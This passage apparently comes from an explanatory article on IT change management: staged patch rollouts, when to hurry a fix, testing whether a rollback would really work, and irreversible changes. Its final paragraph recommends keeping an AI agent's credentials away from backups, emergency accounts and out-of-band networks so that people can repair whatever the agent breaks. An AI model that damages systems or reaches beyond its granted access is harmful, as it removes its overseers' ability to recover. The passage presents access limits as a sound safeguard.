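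Staging carries a similar cost while some machines wait. Vercel offers stages of 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users at six hours each, according to paddo. If a company released a patch on that schedule and then sent it to everyone, the average delay would be

(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.50) × 6 = 18.6 hours

With one-hour stages it would be about three hours. That is still long enough to catch a fault that crashes machines immediately, like CrowdStrike's.

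Most flaws probably don't require more haste than this. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Some exploitation goes unnoticed, and companies can't be sure which flaws attackers will choose. But companies could reserve the shortest schedule for flaws already under attack or exposed to the internet, and put fixes for the others through the ordinary stages and tests.

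### Approving a change that someone may have to undo

A manager who approves a change because "we can always roll it back" is predicting that the network, logins and backups needed for the rollback will still work after the change. That prediction is nearly always right for a new button on a website, but a faulty firewall rule may block the connection needed to remove it.

Before approving a change of the second kind, the manager can ask the engineer how the rollback would work if the change went as badly as it could. The engineer should be able to name the connection that will carry the command, the account that will send it and the place where the old settings are stored. If any of these depends on what is being changed, the company doesn't yet have a rollback. The manager should also ask when somebody last carried out the procedure and how long it took.

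If the answers are poor, the company can often reduce the risk with little effort. It can change one router first, or set the router to reverse the change unless someone confirms it. When neither is possible, it can send a technician to the building before making the change. The trip takes three hours, as in the earlier example, but the service keeps running during that time.

The manager should also decide who will watch for trouble and for how long, because a rollback can't begin until someone notices a fault. An engineer who makes a change at 4:50 p.m. and leaves at 5 can watch it for only ten minutes. Slack found that engineers hesitated to use unfamiliar rollback tools for fear of making things worse, so it trained them repeatedly and encouraged them to roll back often. The manager can help by stating in advance which symptoms justify a rollback, so that nobody has to ask permission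 during an outage.

Rollback can't undo some changes, such as an app release that customers have already installed on their phones. Deleting a database column can also be permanent, and turning off the new feature afterward doesn't restore the column. paddo recommends adding the new version before removing the old one and keeping both working long enough to allow a change of mind. The manager can approve the addition now and decide on the removal weeks later.

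A manager can't ask how each of an AI agent's commands would be rolled back, so they have to decide what the agent can access. If its credentials don't cover the backups, the emergency accounts or the out-of-band network, people can still use those to repair whatever else it breaks.
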